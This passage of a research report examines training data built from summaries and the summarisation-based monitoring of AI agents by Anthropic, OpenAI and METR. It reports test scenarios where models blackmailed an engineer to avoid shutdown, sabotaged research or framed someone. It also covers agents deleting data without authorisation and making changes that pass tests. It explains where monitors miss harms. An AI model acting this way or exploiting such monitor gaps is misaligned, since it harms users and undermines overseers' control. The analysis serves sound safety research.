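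Much of the gain on the first test didn't require books or summaries. When the researchers trained ProLong on claims about short stories averaging 742 tokens, it scored 63.0% on that test, though only 24.1% on NoCha. Training on claims about a single chapter worked slightly better than training on claims that combined several chapters, even for judging multi-chapter claims. That is a little disappointing, since outlines should make it easier to combine distant events. The researchers did not train a model on the claims written directly from the books, so it is unclear how much the cleaner data helped.

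### Questions from several levels of summary

In *Scaling Instruction-Tuned LLMs to Million-Token Contexts via Hierarchical Synthetic Data Generation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) used summaries at more than one level. They wanted to extend the context window of Llama 3.1 8B from 128,000 tokens to a million. Few documents are that long, so they combined up to 12 books into a single training example.

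Their pipeline divides each book into sections of 12,000 tokens and passages of 4,000, and summarises the book at each level. The first question comes from the summary of the whole book, the next from a section, and the next from a passage within that section. The pipeline then either writes more questions about that passage or moves to another part of the book. Other questions connect two to four passages. After each new book, the training example includes further questions about earlier books, so the model has to look back over a long stretch of text. The pipeline wrote 582,900 questions and answers about 7,772 books, and only the answers counted in training.

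The table shows results on InfiniteBench, a set of tasks with inputs of around 100,000 tokens.

| Task | Original model | Trained on up to 180,000 tokens | Trained on up to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tasks | 51.3 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| Looking up a value in a long list | 42.7 | 88.7 | 57.3 |
| Questions about novels | 24.8 | 34.3 | 32.0 |
| Summarising | 27.6 | 24.0 | 23.1 |

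The lookup task accounts for about 70% of the average gain at 180,000 tokens, but the model's answers about novels also improved considerably. Its summaries got worse, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.2 to 65.1 after the full training. The gain at a million tokens may be smaller because the models had too little training at that length, as He and colleagues suggest. On inputs longer than 128,000 tokens, their models did much better than the original model with an extended context window and no further training.

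The summary of the whole book seems to have contributed little, since removing it in a smaller experiment lowered the average only from 58.6 to 58.0. The size of the model that wrote the questions also made only a modest difference. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own training questions, its average still rose to 57.2, so a small model working on short pieces can produce useful training data for itself.

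### When synthetic claims help

*SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) tested claims made from summaries of scientific papers, government reports, meetings and stories. GPT-4o condensed each document to at most 1,000 words, wrote true claims from the summary, then made false versions by adding invented information or contradicting the source. The scores below are F1, where 1 is perfect.

| Model and further training | New synthetic claims | Sentences from model-written summaries | Claims about financial reports |
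|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Llama, short human-written examples | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Llama, several kinds of synthetic claim | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama, both | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen, one kind of synthetic claim at a time | 0.79–0.82 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.60–0.62 |

The synthetic claims helped the weaker model on two of the three tests, and worked best alongside human-written examples. They made the stronger model worse on two tests. On financial reports, Llama's best score after training was about the same as Qwen's score before training.

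Longer training documents improved results, and mixing contradictions with invented additions did too in most cases. GPT-4o also rated Llama's explanations as better supported after training. Elaraby and Maheswari did not compare these claims with ones written from the full documents, so their results show when such training data is useful, but not whether summaries are the best way to make it.

### How a summary error becomes a wrong label

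A claim gets its label from the summary, but the model being trained reads the source. If the summary is wrong, the model can learn to give an answer that the source contradicts.

In the invented Victorian novel from the previous section, Ruth notices a suspicious date on her father's will. Suppose the chapter outline gets her reaction wrong.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| The novel | Ruth notices the date and says nothing to Thomas |
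| The outline | Ruth notices the date and confronts Thomas |
| Claim with the label "true" | Ruth notices the date on the will and confronts Thomas over supper |
| Claim with the label "false" | Ruth notices the date on the will but hides her suspicion from Thomas over supper |
| Check against the outline | Approves both labels |
| Check against the chapter | Rejects both labels |

Both labels are wrong because the pipeline happened to change the detail that the outline had already got wrong. Training therefore penalises a model for reading the chapter correctly and pushes it to disregard the text. In LongPage, the same mistake would affect only the plan, but here it is in the answer.

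Omissions can also cause wrong labels. The outline might not mention that Thomas gave Ruth's chair to his clerk. If a model invented that detail for a claim meant to be false, the claim would be true of the book, and the outline would not show the error.

Questions from NarrativeQA show that this happens in practice, even with summaries written by people. *Long-Span Question-Answering* (Bohnet, Swersky and colleagues, 2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 500 of the questions using the full text. AI graders that saw only the official answers marked about 65% of its answers correct. A grader that could read the full text marked more correct. This grader was also Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it might have favoured its own answers, but a manual review confirmed that many of the official answers were wrong. The paper traced the errors to the Wikipedia summaries.

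Some questions don't fit the source at all. *L-Eval* (2023) reports cases in which the main character in the question never appears in the text. *LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) corrected a subset of the questions with help from people and models.

CLIPPER shows that checking claims against a summary can miss invalid ones. GPT-4o compared each claim with the outlines and book summary, and the researchers disagreed with it on only one of the 72 pairs they reviewed. But it rejected only 2.4% of the claims, while a reader who knew the books found six of a sample of 66 (9.1%) invalid. Those six may not all come from errors in the outlines, because some false versions were ambiguous. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 18%.

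Elaraby and Maheswari had three annotators compare 540 claims with the source text, and the annotators agreed with 97% to 99% of the labels. These sources were at most 4,000 tokens long, so the summaries had less to leave out and the annotators could read everything. Error rates for whole books are probably higher.

### What a check against the source costs

In CLIPPER, checking a claim against the outlines cost about 0.6 cents. Checking it against the full text would require the model to read almost ten times as many tokens as all the outlines and the summary contain. Rereading the book for every claim would take about 1.7 billion tokens for 19,000 claims. Checking all of a book's claims together, around 40 on average, would reduce this to about 43 million.

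The checker would need even less compute if it read only the chapters the explanation cites, which average about 3,900 tokens each. This would catch the mistake about Ruth but miss a contradiction in a chapter the explanation doesn't cite.

The checking model also has to be good at the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged only 40.3% of NoCha pairs correctly, so Pham and colleagues did not use it to validate the claims it had written from full books. A much stronger model can now check training data for a weaker one, but this doesn't help a developer whose best model is the one in training.

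Human checkers are more reliable but far more expensive. At the rate *FABLES* paid its readers, checking a claim costs about $1.65, over 30 times as much as making one, not counting the time spent reading the book. Developers can realistically have people check only a sample, which gives an estimate of the error rate but leaves most of the wrong labels in place.

### What "Teaching Claude Why" changed

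Alignment training also uses large amounts of model-written text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used such text to make Claude models less likely to take seriously harmful actions to reach a goal. In fictional test scenarios, earlier models sometimes did this, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The first set of experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

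| Added training data | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations much like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI's replies include more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

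The first kind of data showed the right behaviour in every example but had only a small effect, and adding the reasons made a much larger difference. The advice data worked as well as a set 28 times larger, even though the user faces the dilemma in that data and the AI faces it in the tests. The model trained on the advice data also did best on a broader automated assessment. The broader result matters because training on close copies of a test can lower the measured rate of misbehaviour without making the model behave better elsewhere.

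Another set of experiments used stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave. Together, they reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents lowered rates of misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

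These are large effects, but Anthropic measured them on its own models in a limited set of scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations. They also found that the models gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about their own, so the training had not fully shaped how the models saw themselves.

### Whether alignment data has come from recursive summarisation

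Anthropic made this data by expanding one fairly short document into many, not by recursive summarisation. To write documents about the constitution, Claude lists about a hundred document types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divides them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafts, rewrites and scores documents of each subtype, with the full constitution in the prompt for drafting and rewriting.

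The advice data also starts from the constitution. Claude lists relevant principles, invents scenarios that test them and drafts conversations. It then rewrites each reply with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing the constitution from the effect of a second attempt.

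There is little reason to compress a source as short as the 2026 constitution, which has about 34,000 tokens according to *Constitutional adapters* (2026) and fits easily in a modern context window. The paper gave its model the full text and an index of sections when the model wrote training stories.

Other recent datasets follow a similar pattern. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) generates documents and questions from a constitution, and includes the constitution in the instructions to the model that answers the questions. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the common practice as splitting a specification into facts or values and writing many documents about each. The pipeline in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) comes slightly closer to summarising, because it extracts key facts from a longer description before expanding them into about 56,000 documents. But a model wrote that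 description for this purpose, and the extraction happens only once.

A limited search found no published alignment dataset made by recursive summarisation, though AI companies may have unpublished ones. Wu and colleagues used human comparisons of summaries as training data in an alignment project, but they were training a model to summarise, not training its general behaviour.

Training data made from summaries has helped models check claims about novels and answer questions about long texts, and plans made from summaries have modestly improved their writing. Nobody has yet shown that such data improves alignment. Using summaries to write alignment examples makes most sense for sources much longer than a constitution, such as months of records of AI agents at work, which probably contain many realistic dilemmas that no one has time to find. Researchers could test this by writing one set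 of examples from summaries of the records and another from the full text, then comparing copies of the same model trained on each.

One source of doubt is that summaries tend to omit an agent's reasons, which made Anthropic's examples effective. The chains of medical summaries lost conclusions more than anything else, and GPT-4's summaries of novels sometimes left out motives. Such a summary may include what an agent did but not why, so a model writing an example from it would have to invent the reason.

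Wrong labels could also do more harm in alignment data than in a reading exercise. One compaction summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting emails. A training example based on that summary would present unauthorised deletion as good behaviour, and it would pass a check against the summary.

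## Monitoring AI systems through summaries: deployment and tests

In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. The company could predict some kinds of misuse, such as spam and fraud, but expected to discover others only after release. Sumers and colleagues adapted recursive summarisation to look for both, and described their system in February 2025.

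Monitoring usually relies on classifiers, models trained to recognise particular kinds of harmful request or reply. A classifier scores each interaction, and the company can calculate how often a user's interactions score badly. This takes little compute, but a classifier mostly finds the harms it was trained to find. Its score also records only how harmful an interaction looked, so nobody can recover a pattern from a list of scores. Anthropic kept its classifiers and ran the summaries alongside them.

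### From one interaction to a report on a user

The system works in five steps:

1. A model summarises each interaction, which may include screenshots as well as text. The summary is a structured record of what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the languages used.
2. The program puts hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, into a single request. The model writes a report that divides the user's activity into types and analyses the harm each might do.
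3. The model assigns a harm rating, following written guidance that defines several tiers of harm with examples of each. It can rate single interactions as well as whole patterns of use.
4. The model cites particular interactions as evidence for what it reports.
5. Anthropic's Safeguards team uses the ratings to decide which reports to read. If a report looks worrying, a reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and can then warn or ban the user.

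The citations let the reviewer find the source of a claim without searching down the tree, which a reader of a book summary would have to do. The summaries can contain anything the user typed, so Anthropic restricts access to them as it does to the originals.

The harm guidance tells the model what to keep before the details are lost, as did the questions that Wu and colleagues added to every summarising request in the 2021 book experiment. For harms that nobody has thought of, the model has only a general instruction to flag anything overtly harmful. This worked at least once, when the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the guidance did not mention. But such attempts are conspicuous, so the example is weak evidence that the instruction would catch subtler harms.

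### What hundreds of clicks reveal together

A click farm that defrauds advertisers differs from someone testing a website in how the interactions relate to each other, as this invented comparison shows. A single click contains almost no information about which of the two it comes from, so a better classifier would not help to find the fraud.

| | Someone testing a website | A click farm |
|---|---|---|
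| One interaction | Opens a page and clicks a button | Opens a page and clicks a button |
| 300 interactions | The same few pages of one product, with notes on what each click did | Many unrelated pages, with one click on an advertisement on each and no interest in the result |
| Score from a check of single interactions | Low every time | Low every time |
| Rating from a report on all 300 | No harm | Probable advertising fraud |

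If 300 interactions ran to 100,000 tokens each, the full record would contain 30 million tokens, far more than a model could read at once. Summaries of 300 tokens each would total 90,000 tokens, which fits in one context window.

The first round of summaries has to keep the right details, though. If every summary read "clicked a button on a website", the model writing the report could detect the repetition but couldn't distinguish fraud from testing. That distinction depends on which page the user visited and what was on it, details that look unimportant in any single interaction. A structured summary with a field for real-world outcomes makes the summarising model more likely to record them.

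Click farms are a fairly easy case for this method because each interaction contains little besides the click, so the first round of summaries keeps it. The first round could omit a harm made up of small parts of long, otherwise ordinary interactions, like the brother's slights in the earlier example of a novel. Summarising a user's history helps with aggregate harms only to the extent that the first-round summaries include their parts.

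### What the quality check measured

Members of the Safeguards team compared a varied sample of summaries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions, which came from real users and from colleagues trying to misuse the feature. They rated each summary's accuracy (whether it contained anything invented) and completeness (whether it captured everything important) as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No", with "Mostly" allowing minor faults. They gave 96% of the summaries at least "Mostly" for accuracy, which the team considered good enough for judging harm, and 98% at least "Mostly" for completeness.

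These results are good, but at these rates a report based on 300 interactions would still draw on about 12 summaries with serious inaccuracies and six with serious omissions. These errors would hardly matter for detecting a click farm, because the other summaries would show the same pattern. But the report could miss a user who does only one harmful thing if the summary of that interaction is one of the six with serious omissions.

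Sumers and colleagues did not rate the user-level reports in the same way because, they explain, these contain more abstract inferences and are harder to measure. Rating one properly would mean reading hundreds of interactions, which is the work the report is supposed to save. They found the reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" in practice, but give no figure.

The researchers compared the user-level harm ratings with reviewers' decisions by measuring precision (the share of flagged users who are causing harm) and recall (the share of harmful users whom the system flags). They used the unpublished results to improve the instructions.

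Recall is difficult to measure here because the reviewers also started from the reports. If a report looked harmless, they had no reason to open the interactions behind it, so a user whose harmful activity never appeared in a summary would count as harmless. Suppose 100 users are causing harm and the reports contain signs of it for only 60. If the system flags 54 of those, its measured recall is 90% but its true recall is 54%. Reviewers also read randomly chosen interactions, but only from users who already looked suspicious. Anthropic's classifiers, which read the original interactions, may catch some of the 40 users whose reports showed no signs of harm.

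### Why high average completeness says little about rare harms

Almost all use of a product like this is harmless, so an average over many interactions mostly measures how well the model summarises harmless ones. Suppose that one interaction in 1,000 is harmful. Then

overall completeness = 0.999 × completeness for harmless interactions + 0.001 × completeness for harmful ones

Suppose 98.1% of the summaries of harmless interactions were complete enough. The overall figure would be 98.0% if the model left the harm out of every summary of a harmful interaction, and 98.1% if it never did. A check on a few hundred summaries could not distinguish these two systems, although the first would be useless for finding harm in single interactions.

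Including deliberate misuse in the sample was therefore sensible, but a separate figure for those interactions would have been more informative than the overall one. To be about 95% confident that the model omits the harm less than 5% of the time, a company would need to check summaries of around 60 interactions it knew to be harmful and find no omissions. Those interactions would also have to involve harms similar to those that matter. Staff who deliberately misuse a product usually make the misuse the main subject of the interaction, and a summary is most likely to mention harm in that case.

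Raters can also miss inconspicuous harms. A rater comparing a summary with a very long interaction has to decide what was important in the interaction, much as the model did. If both overlook the same two lines, the rater will mark the summary complete.

The most direct remedy would be for people to read the original interactions of randomly chosen users whose reports look harmless. If one such user in 1,000 were causing harm, reviewers would have to examine about 3,000 users for a 95% chance of including at least one harmful user. Sumers and colleagues are reluctant to have people read traffic that no system has flagged, because doing so intrudes on users' privacy and there is too much traffic to read.

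Excluding known testers, the most harmful activity the system found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Claude also regularly refused requests that broke the rules. These findings suggest there was little conspicuous misuse in the early months, but for the reasons above they are much weaker evidence about harms that leave few traces.

### Clio: looking for patterns across many users

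Some misuse is spread over many accounts, and a report on one user can't reveal it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Anthropic system that groups conversations by subject instead of by user. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. A program then groups the answers by meaning, and a model writes a title and description for each group from a sample of its members. The system combines these groups into larger ones, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen broad categories and move down to thousands of narrow ones. The upper levels are a kind of summary tree, with material grouped by subject rather than by user or position in a text.

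Clio helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. The coordination was not visible in individual conversations, but it showed up when Clio grouped similar ones from many accounts. Click farms are similarly hard to detect from individual clicks.

| | Hierarchical summarisation | Clio |
|---|---|---|
| What it groups together | Usually one user's interactions | Similar conversations from many users |
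| Main purpose | Flag possible harm for review | Show how people use the system, including uses nobody expected |
| Smallest pattern it can report | One user's activity | A group above a minimum number of accounts and conversations |
| Way back to the source | Citations to particular interactions | Descriptions and counts, with no conversations in the output |

To protect privacy, Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, so a single person doing something dangerous and unusual would probably not appear in the results. The per-user reports have no such minimum, so the two systems cover some of each other's gaps.

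Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But identifying a conversation's subject is much easier than deciding whether something harmful happened in it.

Anthropic made this distinction itself in August 2026, after making the system, now called Anthropic Insights, available to outside researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures apply only to questions about topic. In that work, nobody had validated the system on questions about how Claude behaved or how users felt.

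The appendix also reports that group descriptions tend to overstate harm, the opposite error from omission. This is partly because the instructions slightly favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and partly because Claude tends to name some problem, even a minor one, when asked to characterise a conversation. Ordinary guidance on a legal question can end up in a group described as "uncredentialed legal advice". The description also tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in a group, so it can sound worse than a typical member. About 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description.

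Questions that require an answer for every conversation make this worse. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each one, the model will always find something, and mistakes will seem constant. Anthropic recommends including a "nothing notable" option. Any structured record with a required field for harm carries the same risk.

Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to estimate how common a harm is. Caution is also warranted because two runs on the same data produce different groups, and because around 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics but go into only one group. Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the open-ended groups to understand what each category contains.

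The outside researchers worked from outputs derived from about 250,000 conversations per study and never saw the conversations themselves. Before passing on the results, Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions. Researchers who have only the descriptions would find such an error hard to detect. Reviewers of the per-user reports can catch errors more easily because they can open the interactions and dismiss a false alarm.

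### How other monitors handled long records in 2026

OpenAI has a similar problem with its own coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system in use that March, in which GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed sessions after they ended. It checked the agent's actions and private reasoning for conflicts with the user's intent or company rules, and sent suspicious cases to people.

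OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the more elaborate arrangement the company had by October. Activation probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal state, form the first layer. A model then reviews the activity, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and finally humans respond. As in Anthropic's system, AI models carry out most of the process and humans are involved only at the end. However, OpenAI's system narrows down the cases by investigating them, while Anthropic's published design relies on successive rounds of summarising.

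In 2026, METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments on their own message board. Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, one person reading at the pace of the labellers in the 2021 book experiment would need about 90,000 hours, or about 45 working years, to read the transcripts.

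METR therefore delegated much of the reading to AI models, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise its limit on tokens processed per minute, which went from 40 million to 400 million. According to Hall and Thompson, the investigators still doubted at the end whether their AI had accurately reported what the other AI had done. The spending and the higher limit made it possible to process all the material, but the investigators had the same difficulty as someone judging a summary of a book they have not read.

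### Detection rates for harmful computer use

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, tested monitors on activity known to be harmful. They wrote 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall or finding and leaking confidential data, for an agent with full control of an isolated computer. Agents based on nine language models attempted each task in up to 15 steps. Another model acted as a monitor, and a task counted as detected if the monitor classified it as malicious at any step.

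The researchers gave the monitors either the agent's actions alone or the actions plus the original instruction and the agent's reasoning. For comparison, the researchers also gave the agents 52 ordinary harmful prompts, such as a request for a fake news story. The table shows the average share detected across the nine agents.

| Monitor | Computer tasks, actions only | Computer tasks, with instruction and reasoning | Ordinary harmful prompts, with instruction and reasoning |
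|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 78% | 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 72% | 91% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 76% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 81% | 94% |

Every monitor did worse on computer tasks. An ordinary harmful prompt leads to a single answer that is fairly easy to judge, whereas a command to copy a folder of images might be part of a backup or a theft. The instruction and the agent's reasoning help the monitor tell which. The first two columns are not exactly comparable, because the first excludes tasks that an agent refused before doing anything, and some instructions in the second were so explicit that the monitor hardly needed the actions.

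Tian and colleagues then tried Anthropic's method on one agent, Claude 4 Sonnet, with two of the monitors. A model first summarised the individual steps, then combined the summaries into an overall report. Before this change, the Claude 4 Sonnet monitor had detected 77% of the tasks and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitor 75%. Summarising in two stages raised both rates, and the stronger monitor gained more. The reported gain is up to 4% in the abstract of one version of the paper and up to 13% in the latest version. With 52 tasks, four percentage points would be about two tasks and 13 about seven.

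It is reasonable to expect some improvement, because the report puts the disabled firewall and the copied files side by side, while a monitor that judges each step separately sees them at different times. But the result comes from one agent and a small set of tasks. A history of 15 steps is also very short compared with the hundreds of interactions in Anthropic's system, so the experiment provides little evidence about aggregate harms like click farms. It mostly shows that an overview helps even when a model could read the whole record.

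A more serious limitation is that every task in this test was harmful. A monitor that called everything malicious would have scored 100%. GPT-4o may have done best because it recognised harm better, or only because it was more inclined to label any task malicious. In real use, nearly all activity is harmless, and false alarms take up reviewers' time.

Summaries might also reduce false alarms. If a monitor judges each step separately and wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps, it will flag at least one step in 26% of harmless 15-step tasks. A monitor that judges the whole task once has only one chance to raise a false alarm. Researchers could test this by running both kinds of monitor on harmless versions of the same tasks.

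### Linking an agent's decisions to evidence

A monitor that looks for malicious activity will miss decisions that are merely different from what the user would have wanted. An agent analysing data might drop incomplete records, for example, which is often reasonable but can change the conclusion. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that point out such decisions and show the user the evidence for them.

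The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph method uses a program to organise the agent's history instead of asking a model to summarise it. The program cuts the history into small pieces and gives each an identifier that records where it came from. It then joins pieces that belong together into what the paper calls a behaviour, which in a work session consists of a demand, the agent's action and the response. Related behaviours form larger groups, and the program records explicit links between groups. For a collection of code, a behaviour instead consists of a condition, an operation and a result, and the program selects the parts that match the task description, along with their immediate neighbours.

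A language model reads the organised evidence only at the end, when it decides which choices the user should check. The earlier steps follow fixed rules, so they cannot invent a fact or alter an instruction, though the program can still leave out relevant code. The monitor works from the original history, so it is unaffected when the agent's own compaction summaries lose rules.

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentMonBench with three parts of 100 examples each:

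- In SpecGAP, they delete several requirements from a task description. The monitor has to notice that the code does something important that the description no longer specifies, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- In SilentSwap, they make five changes to a program that contradict its documentation but pass all its existing tests. One example replaces a check for exactly matching answers with a check for similar meaning, which changes what a score means.
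- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only the history before the objection, and has to identify the decision the user would object to. In one example, an agent's clean-up routine could delete data that the user wanted to keep.

Eight models were tested as monitors, with and without the graph. The table shows their average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Scores for finding evidence come from fixed rules, and scores for understanding average two AI judges' verdicts.

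| Part of the benchmark | Finding the evidence, without graph | Finding the evidence, with graph | Understanding the decision, without graph | Understanding the decision, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 38.9 | 48.4 | 34.8 | 40.4 |
| SilentSwap | 40.5 | 55.8 | 41.3 | 43.9 |
| FeedbackTrace | 50.5 | 56.4 | 42.1 | 46.9 |

The graph improved every average, but it helped the monitors find evidence more than it helped them understand it. The difference is largest for SilentSwap, where the monitors got much better at locating the changed code but only slightly better at explaining the change. This may not matter much to a person who will check the evidence anyway, since they mainly need to be directed to the right lines.

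One exception was GPT-5.6 Terra, which understood the decisions in FeedbackTrace slightly less well with the graph, though it found the evidence slightly more often. Even with the graph, the best models were still far from reliable, pointing to at least one correct piece of evidence in only 61% of the real sessions.

Longer records made the task harder. Without the graph, the average rate at which three of the models found evidence in real sessions fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third. The graph raised the rate for the longest third by about 11 percentage points. Those sessions were typically around 86,000 tokens long, and a single computer-use interaction in Anthropic's system can be several times as long.

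This decline is a reason to condense the record, by summary or by graph, even when all of it fits in the context window. Sun and colleagues compared their method with the unorganised original and with another way of retrieving code, but not with summaries. A summary tree with citations could well match their method on real sessions, where the main problem is that the evidence is scattered through a long text. It would probably do worse on SilentSwap, because the difference between an exact match and a similar one is the sort of detail that summaries drop.

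They also built the graph into a review tool for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, examples derived from the validation data (the data set aside for checking a model) had got into the training data and produced an apparent improvement. In another, a new method had beaten the old one after getting a larger search budget. Codex disclosed the key issue in all five tasks with the tool and in none without it. In the task with no stated priority between two measures of success, Codex asked the user, who chose accuracy.

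These five cases are examples of useful reports to a user. Each identifies a specific decision, explains why it matters and gives the evidence for it. There are too few cases to give a success rate, and the benchmark scores the monitor's findings rather than what people do with them. A natural next experiment would be to give users the same agent's work with either a plain summary, a summary with citations or an evidence graph, and count how many bad decisions they catch in half an hour.
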